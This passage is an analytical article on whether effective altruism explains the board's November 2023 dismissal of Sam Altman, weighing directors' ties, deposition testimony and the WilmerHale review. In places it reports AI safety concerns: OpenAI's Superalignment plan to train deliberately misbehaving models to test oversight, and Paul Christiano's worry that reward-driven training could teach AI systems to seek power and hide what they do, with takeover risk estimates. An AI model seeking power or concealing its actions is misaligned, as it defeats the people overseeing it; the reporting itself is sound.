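Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, Sutskever had the most responsibility for AI safety, and he was also among the people who had done most to advance AI's capabilities. As a doctoral student in Toronto, he helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program whose success led much of the field to adopt neural networks. He left Google at the end of 2015 to co-found OpenAI, where he argued that neural networks would keep improving as their size, data and computing power increased.

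By 2023 Sutskever was spending much of his time on what would happen if AI became much cleverer than people. In July OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project led by Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control such systems. OpenAI set aside for it a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, and warned that these systems could lead to human extinction and might arrive within the decade.

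The usual way of training a chatbot relies on people to judge its answers. This stops working once the answers are too difficult for people to judge, because the system may learn to produce work that only looks good. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system about as capable as a human researcher and have many copies of it work on the problem. Other AI systems would help people check the results. The team would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught them.

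Sutskever had talked for years about the danger of very advanced AI. In the 2019 documentary *iHuman*, he compared how such an AI might treat people to how people treat animals. People don't hate animals, he said, but they don't ask their permission before building a road through their habitat. In February 2022, he suggested that existing large neural networks might be "slightly conscious".

The Atlantic reported just after the firing that Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy for a meeting of OpenAI's leaders. It represented an "unaligned" AI, one that doesn't do what people intend, and he set it on fire to symbolise OpenAI's commitment to its founding principles. Employees also told the magazine that he would urge people to "feel the AGI" and had led a chant of the phrase at a Christmas party. Fortune (2023) used this reporting in its article about effective altruism to suggest that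 Sutskever had a "penchant for cult-like behavior".

Burning the effigy shows that Sutskever cared about alignment and liked theatrical gestures, but it is hardly evidence of effective altruism. The ceremony took place in front of OpenAI's management at a company event and concerned the company's own mission.

Sutskever had no known job, governing post or grant that linked him personally to an effective altruist organisation. He doesn't seem to have called himself an effective altruist, or to have publicly denied being one. OpenAI took money from Open Philanthropy in 2017, and he sat on the board with Holden Karnofsky for about four years. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers belonged to the movement, and at least one member of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had worked for FTX's charitable arm. Sutskever must have known quite a few effective altruists, but it was difficult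 to work on AI safety in San Francisco without meeting them. He testified that he had "vague knowledge" of Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, which suggests that he did not follow the movement very closely.

His next move fits this picture, although it cannot prove what he believed when he voted. In June 2024 he founded a company called Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which Sutskever hoped would protect it from commercial pressure. Its early investors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had spent much of 2023 attacking people who feared AI. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest $5 billion. Many effective altruists think that starting another company to race towards superintelligence makes everyone less safe, but others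 have joined such companies, so his decision is weak evidence either way.

### Where the fear of AI comes from

People worried about intelligent machines decades before effective altruism existed and made AI one of its main causes. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that machines would eventually outstrip human abilities and that people should expect them to take control. In 1965 his former colleague I. J. Good described how a machine better than people at designing machines could set off an "intelligence explosion". *What evidence is there...*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about the motives for the firing, uses this history to argue against calling Sutskever an effective altruist. It describes AI risk as a cause within effective altruism but also as a separate field that began to spread before the movement existed.

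The reasons behind the concern matter more than the dates. Effective altruists who work on AI have usually, at least in principle, compared it with other problems by asking how many people each one affects, how much an extra dollar or worker would help, and whether others are already dealing with it. Someone who chose AI this way should be willing to leave it if work on malaria or factory farming turned out to do more good for the same effort.

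Nothing in Sutskever's career suggests that he came to AI through effective altruism. He was studying neural networks in the early 2000s, before anyone used the phrase in this sense, and his worry about superintelligence grew out of his belief that he and his colleagues were about to build it. People can fear a technology without first comparing it with other causes, such as malaria prevention. They may fear it because it endangers them, or because they helped design it and feel responsible.

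Effective altruism may well have influenced Sutskever, even though he held no post in the movement. By 2023, effective altruists had spent years funding AI safety research and training people to do it, and much of the field's vocabulary had passed through their conferences and forums. A researcher who talked about "misaligned superintelligence" was using ideas the movement had helped to spread, whether or not he knew it. But the same ideas reached Altman and Brockman, who worked at the same company and talked to many of the same people, and they were on the other side of the dispute.

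### D'Angelo, Moskovitz and a seat at Asana

Semafor counted D'Angelo as an effective altruist mainly because of his long association with Moskovitz, a former colleague at Facebook. According to Asana's *Adam D'Angelo*, he held senior jobs at Facebook from June 2005 to June 2008 and was its chief technology officer for the last year and a half. He joined the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in December 2008, and started Quora in 2009.

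Those dates weaken the case. D'Angelo joined Asana's board before effective altruism had a name, and more than two years before Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up their foundation. He was helping a former colleague with a company that makes work-management software. Nobody has reported that D'Angelo gave money to effective altruist causes, advised Open Philanthropy or attended the movement's conferences, though he and Moskovitz may have discussed AI many times, and their friendship may have changed as Moskovitz became the movement's largest donor.

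D'Angelo's seat on Asana's board also gave Moskovitz only limited influence over him. Moskovitz was Asana's chief executive until 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Dustin Moskovitz*, so he formally answered to the board, including D'Angelo. Moskovitz held most of the shareholders' votes and could have replaced him, but D'Angelo, the founder of Quora, would have had little to fear from losing the seat.

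It is unclear who suggested D'Angelo for OpenAI's board in April 2018. Karnofsky was then a director, and Moskovitz's money was funding the grant that had brought him there, so one of them may have recommended D'Angelo. D'Angelo also had a business tie to Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator when it invested in Quora in 2014 and admitted the company to its training programme. If business ties are treated as evidence of loyalty, this one counts too, and it links D'Angelo to Altman, whom he voted to dismiss.

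Semafor also argued that D'Angelo had repeatedly echoed the movement's concerns about AI. His signature on the extinction statement partly supports this, but his posts on X in the months before the vote give a different impression. In August 2023 he wrote that it was "so incredible" that people alive today would live through the creation of artificial general intelligence. In October he looked forward to AI spreading through the world more quickly.

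On 17 September D'Angelo recommended an essay by the researcher Nora Belrose on how a pause in AI research might backfire, calling it "a pretty good articulation" of the unintended consequences. Belrose had published it on the EA Forum, as part of a debate among effective altruists about whether to pause. D'Angelo had therefore come across the movement's arguments, but effective altruists took both sides, so his opinion is a poor guide to whether he was one of them.

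Some people who read these posts after the firing concluded that D'Angelo was not worried about AI at all, and were surprised that OpenAI had made him a director. Others pointed out that he had signed the statement in May. He seems to have been excited about AI and also to have thought that it might go terribly wrong, and Altman said much the same about himself.

### Quora's chatbots

D'Angelo also had a business interest in AI that was unrelated to Moskovitz. Early in 2023 Quora launched Poe, an app that gave people access to chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Users could also make their own chatbots, and in late October Quora began paying those who did. D'Angelo's cheerful posts that month were about this payment program. He thought it would help smaller AI developers earn the money they needed to train bigger models.

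Less than two weeks later, on 6 November, OpenAI announced that customers would be able to build personalised versions of ChatGPT and offer them in a store. This made OpenAI a much larger competitor to Poe, which D'Angelo was running while he sat on OpenAI's board. When he helped dismiss Altman on 17 November, some people concluded that this competition was the real reason.

D'Angelo did have a conflict of interest, similar to the one over which Reid Hoffman had left the board in March. But OpenAI's models were among Poe's main attractions, so D'Angelo had as much reason to want a stable OpenAI as a weak one. Nobody has produced evidence that he voted as he did to help Quora.

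Poe is more useful as evidence of his attitude to AI. In the autumn of 2023 D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was trying to put as many chatbots as possible in front of as many people as possible, and to help small companies build larger models. He fits poorly with critics' description of an "effective altruist board" that wanted to slow AI down.

### Garrison Lovely's defence

The journalist Garrison Lovely was the first to argue at length that Semafor was wrong about D'Angelo. He published his article in Obsolete on 22 November 2023, while Altman was still negotiating the details of his return. His main evidence was that he could find no sign of D'Angelo's involvement in the movement.

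Lovely also disputed the explanation Semafor based on its count, that the movement's inexperience and isolation had helped make the firing such a mess. He replied that half of the people who fired Altman (D'Angelo and Sutskever) were senior executives of multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. He found it absurd that two effective altruists could have made their more experienced colleagues incompetent.

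He belonged to the movement and wrote when it badly wanted to share the blame, so he was not a neutral judge. But he accepted that Toner and McCauley had deep ties to effective altruism, and called OpenAI's denial "bullshit". A writer who only wanted to protect the movement would probably have left that out.

His argument about experience is weaker than his argument about ties. Sutskever had spent his career in research, and running a neural network laboratory is poor preparation for removing a popular chief executive. D'Angelo had the relevant experience, but the firing still went badly. Semafor had also confused whether the directors were competent with whether they were effective altruists.

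### Altman's own ties

Altman would pass several of the tests that people used on Sutskever and D'Angelo. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Few people outside a small circle were saying such things in public at the time. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei and Karnofsky, who was the most prominent effective altruist working on grants for AI safety.

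That summer Y Combinator, whose president was Altman, accepted the movement's careers charity, 80,000 Hours, into its programme for start-ups. The charity got some money, advice from experienced founders and a respected name to put on its website. Two years later, OpenAI received its grant from Open Philanthropy. Altman had therefore supported one of the movement's charities and benefited from its largest funder. No one has documented comparable ties between D'Angelo and the movement.

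None of this was secret or strange. Y Combinator supported hundreds of organisations, and OpenAI needed money. Some effective altruists later asked with regret why the movement had put so much money and talent into a company run by someone they had come to distrust. They saw Altman as an outsider with whom the movement had made a bad deal, not as a member who had gone astray.

Altman kept warning about AI as ChatGPT made him famous. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* covers a January 2023 conversation with the journalist Connie Loizos, in which he described the worst outcome as "lights out for all of us" and said he wanted to see far more work on safety. He also complained that traditional AI safety thinkers revealed more about themselves than they meant to when they imagined what AI would be like. A few months later he called for an international agency with the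 power to inspect AI laboratories, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants. Asked whether people in his field discussed the existential questions with one another, he said they did so constantly, in group chats that included rival companies.

Altman was also openly critical of effective altruism. McMillan and Seetharaman reported in the week of the firing that he had called it an "incredibly flawed movement" with "very weird emergent behavior". By "emergent" he presumably meant that well-meaning people were producing strange results as a group. This is the clearest statement about the movement from any of the four men, and by the rule that a person's own words come first, it establishes that Altman was not an effective altruist. He had good reason to say so, since his company was worried about being taken for part of the movement, but nothing else he did is strong enough evidence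 to cast doubt on his statement.

### Brockman's essay and his silence on the statement

Less is known about Brockman's opinions. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had become interested in some of the movement's ideas years earlier through Karnofsky. Nobody has reported as much about D'Angelo. As far as is known, Brockman never held a post at an effective altruist organisation, and he seems never to have called himself an effective altruist.

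On 22 May 2023, Brockman, Altman and Sutskever published an essay on OpenAI's website arguing that superintelligence would be more powerful than any earlier technology and that, because it might pose an existential risk, the world could not just react to problems as they arose. They proposed an international authority that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict them if necessary. The extinction statement came out eight days later. Brockman was not among the prominent names on it, and some people who overlooked the essay assumed that he did not share the concern.

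Sutskever, Altman and Brockman all put their names to the same text about the dangers of superintelligence, and six months later Sutskever voted to remove the other two. They agreed that AI might be catastrophic, so their split in November was over something else. In 2025 Brockman became one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes many of the AI laws that effective altruists support. His donations show that a shared fear of AI is a poor guide to a person's politics, though they came too late to be evidence of what he thought in 2023.

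### One set of tests for four directors

The table applies the same tests to all four men as they stood in November 2023.

| Test | Sutskever | D'Angelo | Altman | Brockman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own words about the movement | None known | None known | Critical | None known |
| Post or job at an effective altruist organisation | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Employer funded by Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, from 2017 | None known | OpenAI, from 2017 | OpenAI, from 2017 |
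| Public warning that AI could be catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leading effective altruists he knew | Karnofsky | Moskovitz, Karnofsky | Karnofsky | Karnofsky |

If ties as loose as those in the last three rows are enough, the whole board qualified, including Altman. His case would be stronger than D'Angelo's, because his organisations and the movement's had exchanged money and help. The phrase "effective altruist board" would then not distinguish the directors who fired Altman from those they removed, or explain why they disagreed. If the test requires a post, a job or a person's own statement, none of the four meets it.

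Nobody seems to have applied the looser standard consistently. Semafor did not mention that Altman had signed the same statement as D'Angelo, or ask whether Brockman's talks with Karnofsky gave him "deep ties". Most likely, people knew that four directors had fired Altman and had heard that effective altruists were responsible, so they searched for connections in the backgrounds of those four but not the other two. Most leading figures in the AI industry have met, so such a search nearly always finds something.

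D'Angelo had known Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for much of the effective altruism movement, for almost two decades. A defender of Semafor could argue that this set his tie apart, and it is a good reason to look more closely at him than at someone who had once met Karnofsky. Reporters and effective altruists did look, but three years later they have still not found a donation, a speech or a role in the movement.

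### Paul Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 OpenAI gained a director with much closer ties to effective altruism than Sutskever or D'Angelo had. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, announced that the researcher Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. D'Angelo and Altman also sit on the foundation's board. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the board of the for-profit company, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) instead described him as a full director on both boards.

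Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did some of the early work on training AI models with human feedback, the method that later made ChatGPT possible. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. In 2024 he joined the predecessor of the American government's centre for AI standards, and he is now a senior technical adviser at the centre. He will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in evaluations of AI models.

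The Foundation's account of his career leaves out his history with effective altruism. In the early 2010s he wrote a blog called *Rational Altruist* about how to do the most good. In 2017 he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemate. The Alignment Research Center has received money from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he became one of the first trustees of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, and he stepped down the following year to join the government. Most of these facts are stronger evidence than anything in the table above, though the Foundation understandably wrote about his qualifications instead.

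Christiano is also far more outspoken about the danger of AI than any of the 2023 directors were. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these numbers roughly expressed his own beliefs and did not come from a model. He reasoned that AI systems might soon be able to do all AI research themselves, and that each improvement would then produce more and better researchers. If this feedback is strong enough, he expects more progress in six months than in nearly a decade before. He also fears that companies are training AI systems to get as much reward as possible, which could teach the systems to seek power and hide what they are doing.

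Christiano does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on course to make this risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could still reduce it considerably, and he wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's practices. Open Philanthropy had given much the same reason for its 2017 grant.

By November, Christiano sounded more worried. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported his new estimate and his demand that AI laboratories stop work on better algorithms "right now". The remarks followed an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), in which he spoke as a private citizen and gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow a government would exist within a year. He wanted the pause to last until companies could protect their models and research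 secrets from theft, because a country that stole them could carry on when everyone else wanted to stop.

The press was once quick to call Christiano an effective altruist. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some employees of the government agency about to hire him objected to his links with the movement and feared for the agency's objectivity. In September 2026, the headlines about his new job on OpenAI's board did not use the label. Axios called him an "AI safety official". Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, used "doomer", a ruder term for someone with the same concern.

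## Whether the ties explain the vote

In November 2023, Toner and McCauley had documented ties to effective altruism, and Sutskever and D'Angelo had none. We can infer little from this about why the four dismissed Altman, because removing him required all four votes and Toner and McCauley could not have done it alone.

A motive that fits only Toner and McCauley therefore can't explain the firing by itself. Someone who blames effective altruism has to show that the two of them persuaded the others, or at least that they would have voted differently without the movement's beliefs. Sworn testimony from *Musk v. Altman* provides fairly good evidence about who persuaded whom, but much weaker evidence about how Toner and McCauley would have voted without those beliefs.

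### Sutskever made the first move

Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He rejected the word "planning" because the idea had not been feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got his chance when several directors left in quick succession. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI*, quoted a reader who called this a plot with Murati that lasted over a year, but Sutskever's answer was only about his own thinking.

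Toner's account of how the firing began matches Sutskever's. In her deposition, which the jury watched in May 2026, she said a starting point was Sutskever coming to her with concerns about Altman, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). Toner and Sutskever contradict each other about later events that week, so they are unlikely to have coordinated their stories. Sutskever also had little to gain from exaggerating his part in the firing, since he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers.

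He later discussed Altman with all three independent directors, who asked him for evidence. He testified that the request "most likely" came from D'Angelo, who wanted to know if he had screenshots, but that all three might have asked together.

Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or perhaps all of the screenshots in it came from Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, and he used a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear" (quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*). When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Sutskever what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered,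 "Termination." He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

Sutskever was the director most preoccupied with superintelligence, but the parts of the memo that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took him through are mostly about management. He complained that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run, and had subtly retaliated against Murati after she criticised him. He also complained that when Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI and wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired, Altman neither accepted nor rejected this. Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright, which suggests that he was not trying to help Anthropic.

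Much of the memo was hearsay. It said Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and he didn't speak to several others the memo named as witnesses. He testified that he had "fully believed" Murati and had since learned how much firsthand knowledge matters. This is a serious criticism of the directors' investigation, but it matters less for explaining their vote, because they could have acted on the memo whether or not it was right.

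Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the removal and D'Angelo probably asked for the evidence, so the two directors without effective altruist posts did much of the early work. The testimony does not support the idea that the two effective altruists, Toner and McCauley, recruited a reluctant Sutskever. They did have doubts of their own. In a 2024 interview reported by Fortune, Toner said that "after years of this kind of thing" all four directors had concluded that they couldn't believe what Altman told them.

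### What the directors complained about

OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave no examples, and the directors were slow to provide any. According to a Business Insider report summarised by the news site The Decoder, Sutskever gave unhappy employees two possible reasons: Altman had assigned the same project to two people, or he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. Neither seemed serious enough to justify firing him. Shear, the second interim chief executive, denied that the firing was about safety. With so little information available, people outside the company came up with their own explanations.

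More specific complaints came out in Toner's 2024 interview and in the depositions.

| Complaint about Altman | Who made it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| He told executives conflicting things and set them against one another | Sutskever, Murati | Honesty |
| He lied to other directors to get Toner off the board | Toner | Honesty |
| He was not open with the board about his interest in OpenAI's start-up fund | Toner | Honesty, oversight |
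| He did not tell the board in advance about ChatGPT | Toner, Zilis | Oversight |
| He gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | Honesty, safety |
| He wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip a safety review | Murati | Honesty, safety |

Altman rejects this picture of him. At the trial he said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

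The best-known complaint is about ChatGPT. Toner testified that she learned of its launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little, but it convinced her that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). One of Altman's defenders argued on X that programmers could already use the model behind ChatGPT. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that a product for the general public is different from a tool for programmers, and that the board should have known it was coming.

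Shivon Zilis, who was still a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication. She was also worried about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company that Altman and Brockman had invested in. Zilis worked for Musk's company Neuralink and Musk's lawyers represented her at the trial, so she was not a neutral witness. But her loyalties were to Musk, not effective altruism, and she had sent Altman a sympathetic message after the firing.

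McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. The Mendocino Voice reported that she described "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour. She also thought that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty, and *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) takes its headline from this part of her testimony.

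Murati is the most useful witness on whether the directors' complaints about Altman were sincere, because she shared many of them and still wanted him back. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said that the board had not followed a trustworthy process in firing him and that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

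The jury heard an unbalanced selection of opinions about Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. OpenAI's lawyers had reason to defend it, and would probably have emphasized an effective altruist plot if they had been able to prove one. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, not why the board had fired him.

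### Where safety comes in

Two of the complaints involve safety. In 2024 Toner said Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well they worked. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked if he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026).

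In his memo, Sutskever described what seems to be the same incident, involving a model called GPT-4 Turbo. He said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. In the memo he accused Altman of lying about the lawyer's opinion, a complaint that doesn't depend on whether the model was safe.

None of the directors has said they fired Altman to slow OpenAI down or to stop a particular system. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they stood by the decision because of the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect the company's mission. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they also took the later departure of senior safety staff as a bad sign. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied that worries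 about the pace of development had not caused the firing, and that in six months they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Marcus objected that the old board had never claimed such worries were the cause, and had complained about candour instead. He was right about the announcement, but Taylor and Summers's denial is still evidence that the firing was not about the speed of AI, because they had no wish to defend their predecessors.

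But honesty and safety are hard to separate completely. A board that doubts its chief executive's word can't know whether the company is careful with dangerous technology, as Marcus pointed out. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, the New Yorker investigation by Farrow and Marantz, raised the same worry in April 2026. According to Semafor's summary, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), people close to Altman doubted both whether he should run the company and whether he could be trusted to lead such a powerful technology.

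A director who expects AI to transform the world has more reason to worry about a dishonest chief executive than one who sees ChatGPT as a clever app. Effective altruism could have influenced the vote by encouraging that expectation, even if no one voted over a specific danger. However, Sutskever shared the expectation without holding any post in the movement, and OpenAI's founding documents assume that AI might transform the world.

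### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The firm conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale concluded that the directors had fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that the announcement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. It also found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of OpenAI's development, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. They had thought that removing Altman would ease the company's management problems. According to the summary, the board had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

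The review criticised the old board for firing Altman in a hurry, without first making a full inquiry, warning important people outside the board or giving him a chance to respond. Taylor nevertheless told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", the television station KION reported.

OpenAI published only this short summary, and Farrow and Marantz reported that no written report existed. Zilis complained at the trial that the public had not learned what really happened. OpenAI's statement about safety deserves some scepticism, because the company had a commercial reason to reassure customers that the firing had nothing to do with unsafe products. It had no such reason to concede that the old board had described its motives accurately, since that meant accepting that the directors had thought Altman was not candid with them.

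The summary of WilmerHale's review doesn't mention effective altruism. If the directors' emails had shown that the movement's leaders were behind the firing, WilmerHale would have had a good chance of finding out. OpenAI's new leaders would also have had a strong incentive to publish that finding, because it would have discredited the people who had called Altman dishonest. The omission is evidence against an organised coup, though not proof, particularly since the people involved could have discussed it by phone.

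### Toner's paper and the fight over her seat

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a CSET paper about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. It presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Altman was furious and tried to force Toner off the board, and within weeks she helped to fire him. People who suspected that effective altruism was behind the firing saw an obvious motive, because Toner came from the movement and had praised a rival co-founded by her former manager's wife.

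Toner said in her 2024 interview that the press had exaggerated the paper's importance, and that the real problem was that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in their trial coverage that Altman had told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, and that this director said she had never suggested it. The director must have been McCauley, the only other woman on the board.

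McCauley's opinion would have mattered because removing Toner also took four votes out of six. Sutskever testified that "at least at one point" he had supported asking Toner to leave, so if Brockman had sided with Altman, they would have needed only one more vote, which McCauley could have supplied. Without Toner, Sutskever, McCauley and D'Angelo would still have been a majority of the five remaining directors, enough to fire Altman. But they would have lost that majority if the board had filled her seat with one of his allies.

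Sutskever's opinion of the paper is evidence that it doesn't explain the firing. He thought it was strange and close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He was therefore on Altman's side of this dispute, but he still voted to fire him. He had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, since well before the paper came out.

The paper shows that Toner thought highly of Anthropic's approach to safety and was willing to say so in public, even though this did OpenAI some harm. That view was common among effective altruists, but it was also her job to write about AI policy. The fight over her seat also gave her a personal motive that didn't depend on effective altruism, since any director might resent a colleague who seemed to be lying to get rid of them.

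### Whether destroying OpenAI could serve its mission

After the firing, OpenAI's executives met the board and warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed this in his deposition and said he thought Toner had put it "even more directly than that".

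People quoted Toner's remark as proof of fanaticism. It sounds like the reasoning critics associate with effective altruism, in which a large and certain loss is acceptable for a speculative benefit to humanity. It is also the best evidence that her priorities differed from those of an ordinary company director, who would see destroying an $80 billion business as a failure almost by definition.

But the remark is a fairly accurate reading of OpenAI's documents, which put the mission ahead of profit. In its Charter, published in 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first.

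Sutskever testified that he could imagine "extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. He and Toner may have disagreed only about whether those circumstances had arrived, and it isn't clear that Toner thought they had. Marcus distinguished between what the directors preferred and what they were prepared to do in the worst case. He pointed out that when nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the board agreed to restore Altman and break itself up rather than let OpenAI collapse.

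Toner also made her remark after the vote, when the company was already in danger. It shows how she thought about the company's survival at that point, but not that she meant her vote to endanger it.

### The call with Anthropic

On the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, published in The Information at the time, reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei about a merger as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. If effective altruists had wanted to hand OpenAI to people they trusted, they would have tried roughly this.

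Sutskever described the discussions under oath. He thought they took place on Saturday 18 November, or possibly Sunday. Toner told the other directors about the proposal on a call, and they then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive.

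When the deposition became public in November 2025, Toner wrote on X that "this part is false". She denied that she had made the call with Anthropic happen and disagreed that the directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute wrote that Sutskever had identified her as suggesting the merger, which goes further than his testimony. He said he didn't know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Either way, his account makes her the point of contact, which conflicts with hers.

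In her deposition, Toner said she had thought the merger "an option worth considering" among a set of difficult ones. This reduces the disagreement somewhat, because a director who hated the idea could easily have mistaken a colleague's willingness to discuss it for support. Sutskever was also recalling a short conversation from two years earlier, and Toner had her reputation to protect. Without notes of the call, there is no good way to tell whose account is more accurate.

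Even if Toner was enthusiastic about the merger, the vote may have had nothing to do with it. According to Palazzolo, the board approached at least four people about the chief executive's job: Amodei; Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub; Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI; and Emmett Shear, who accepted. None of the last three ran an effective altruist organisation. Amodei was an obvious candidate for other reasons, since he had been a senior OpenAI executive until 2020 and had then built one of the few companies with comparable models.

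The search looks improvised. The board first chose Murati, who soon wanted Altman back. Toner later said Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind", which Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* lists among the best quotes of the trial. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a weak source that briefly summarises a news report, adds that former directors called the merger "extremely risky" and considered it because the whole executive team was threatening to resign. If the directors had fired Altman to give OpenAI to Anthropic, they would presumably have asked Anthropic first. Eddy asked Sutskever whether anyone at Anthropic had contacted a director that month, and Sutskever said he had heard only speculation.

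### Were two of them readier to risk the company?

A more modest version of the effective altruist explanation is consistent with most of this evidence. In this version, Sutskever started the process and all four directors distrusted Altman. But many boards distrust a successful chief executive and keep him because dismissing him would cost too much money. Perhaps Toner and McCauley were more willing to accept that cost because their movement had taught them to compare any sum of money with the future of humanity.

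This is plausible, but on 17 November the directors do not seem to have known how much the firing would endanger the company, and if they didn't, they can't have accepted that risk for the sake of humanity. WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilise the company. Sutskever, probably the director who knew the staff best, testified that he hadn't thought employees would "feel strongly either way", and he was badly wrong. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman says he warned the directors on the call in which they dismissed him that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they answered that it was too late to stop.

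The directors could have seen this if they had asked more people. Toner confirmed in her deposition that the board had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers before the vote. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Another possible reason they missed it is that the independent directors owned no shares in OpenAI and had less cause to think about the share price. This applied to D'Angelo as well as to Toner and McCauley. OpenAI had deliberately arranged it so that its directors would not put profit first.

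The modest version fits the following days better, because by then everyone could see that the company might collapse. Sutskever gave in on the Monday, and testified that he had signed the employees' letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley held out until the settlement late on Tuesday. So did D'Angelo, who had no institutional tie to effective altruism and plenty of experience running a company. If the ties had made the difference, one would expect him to have given in when Sutskever did, though four people are too few to prove anything.

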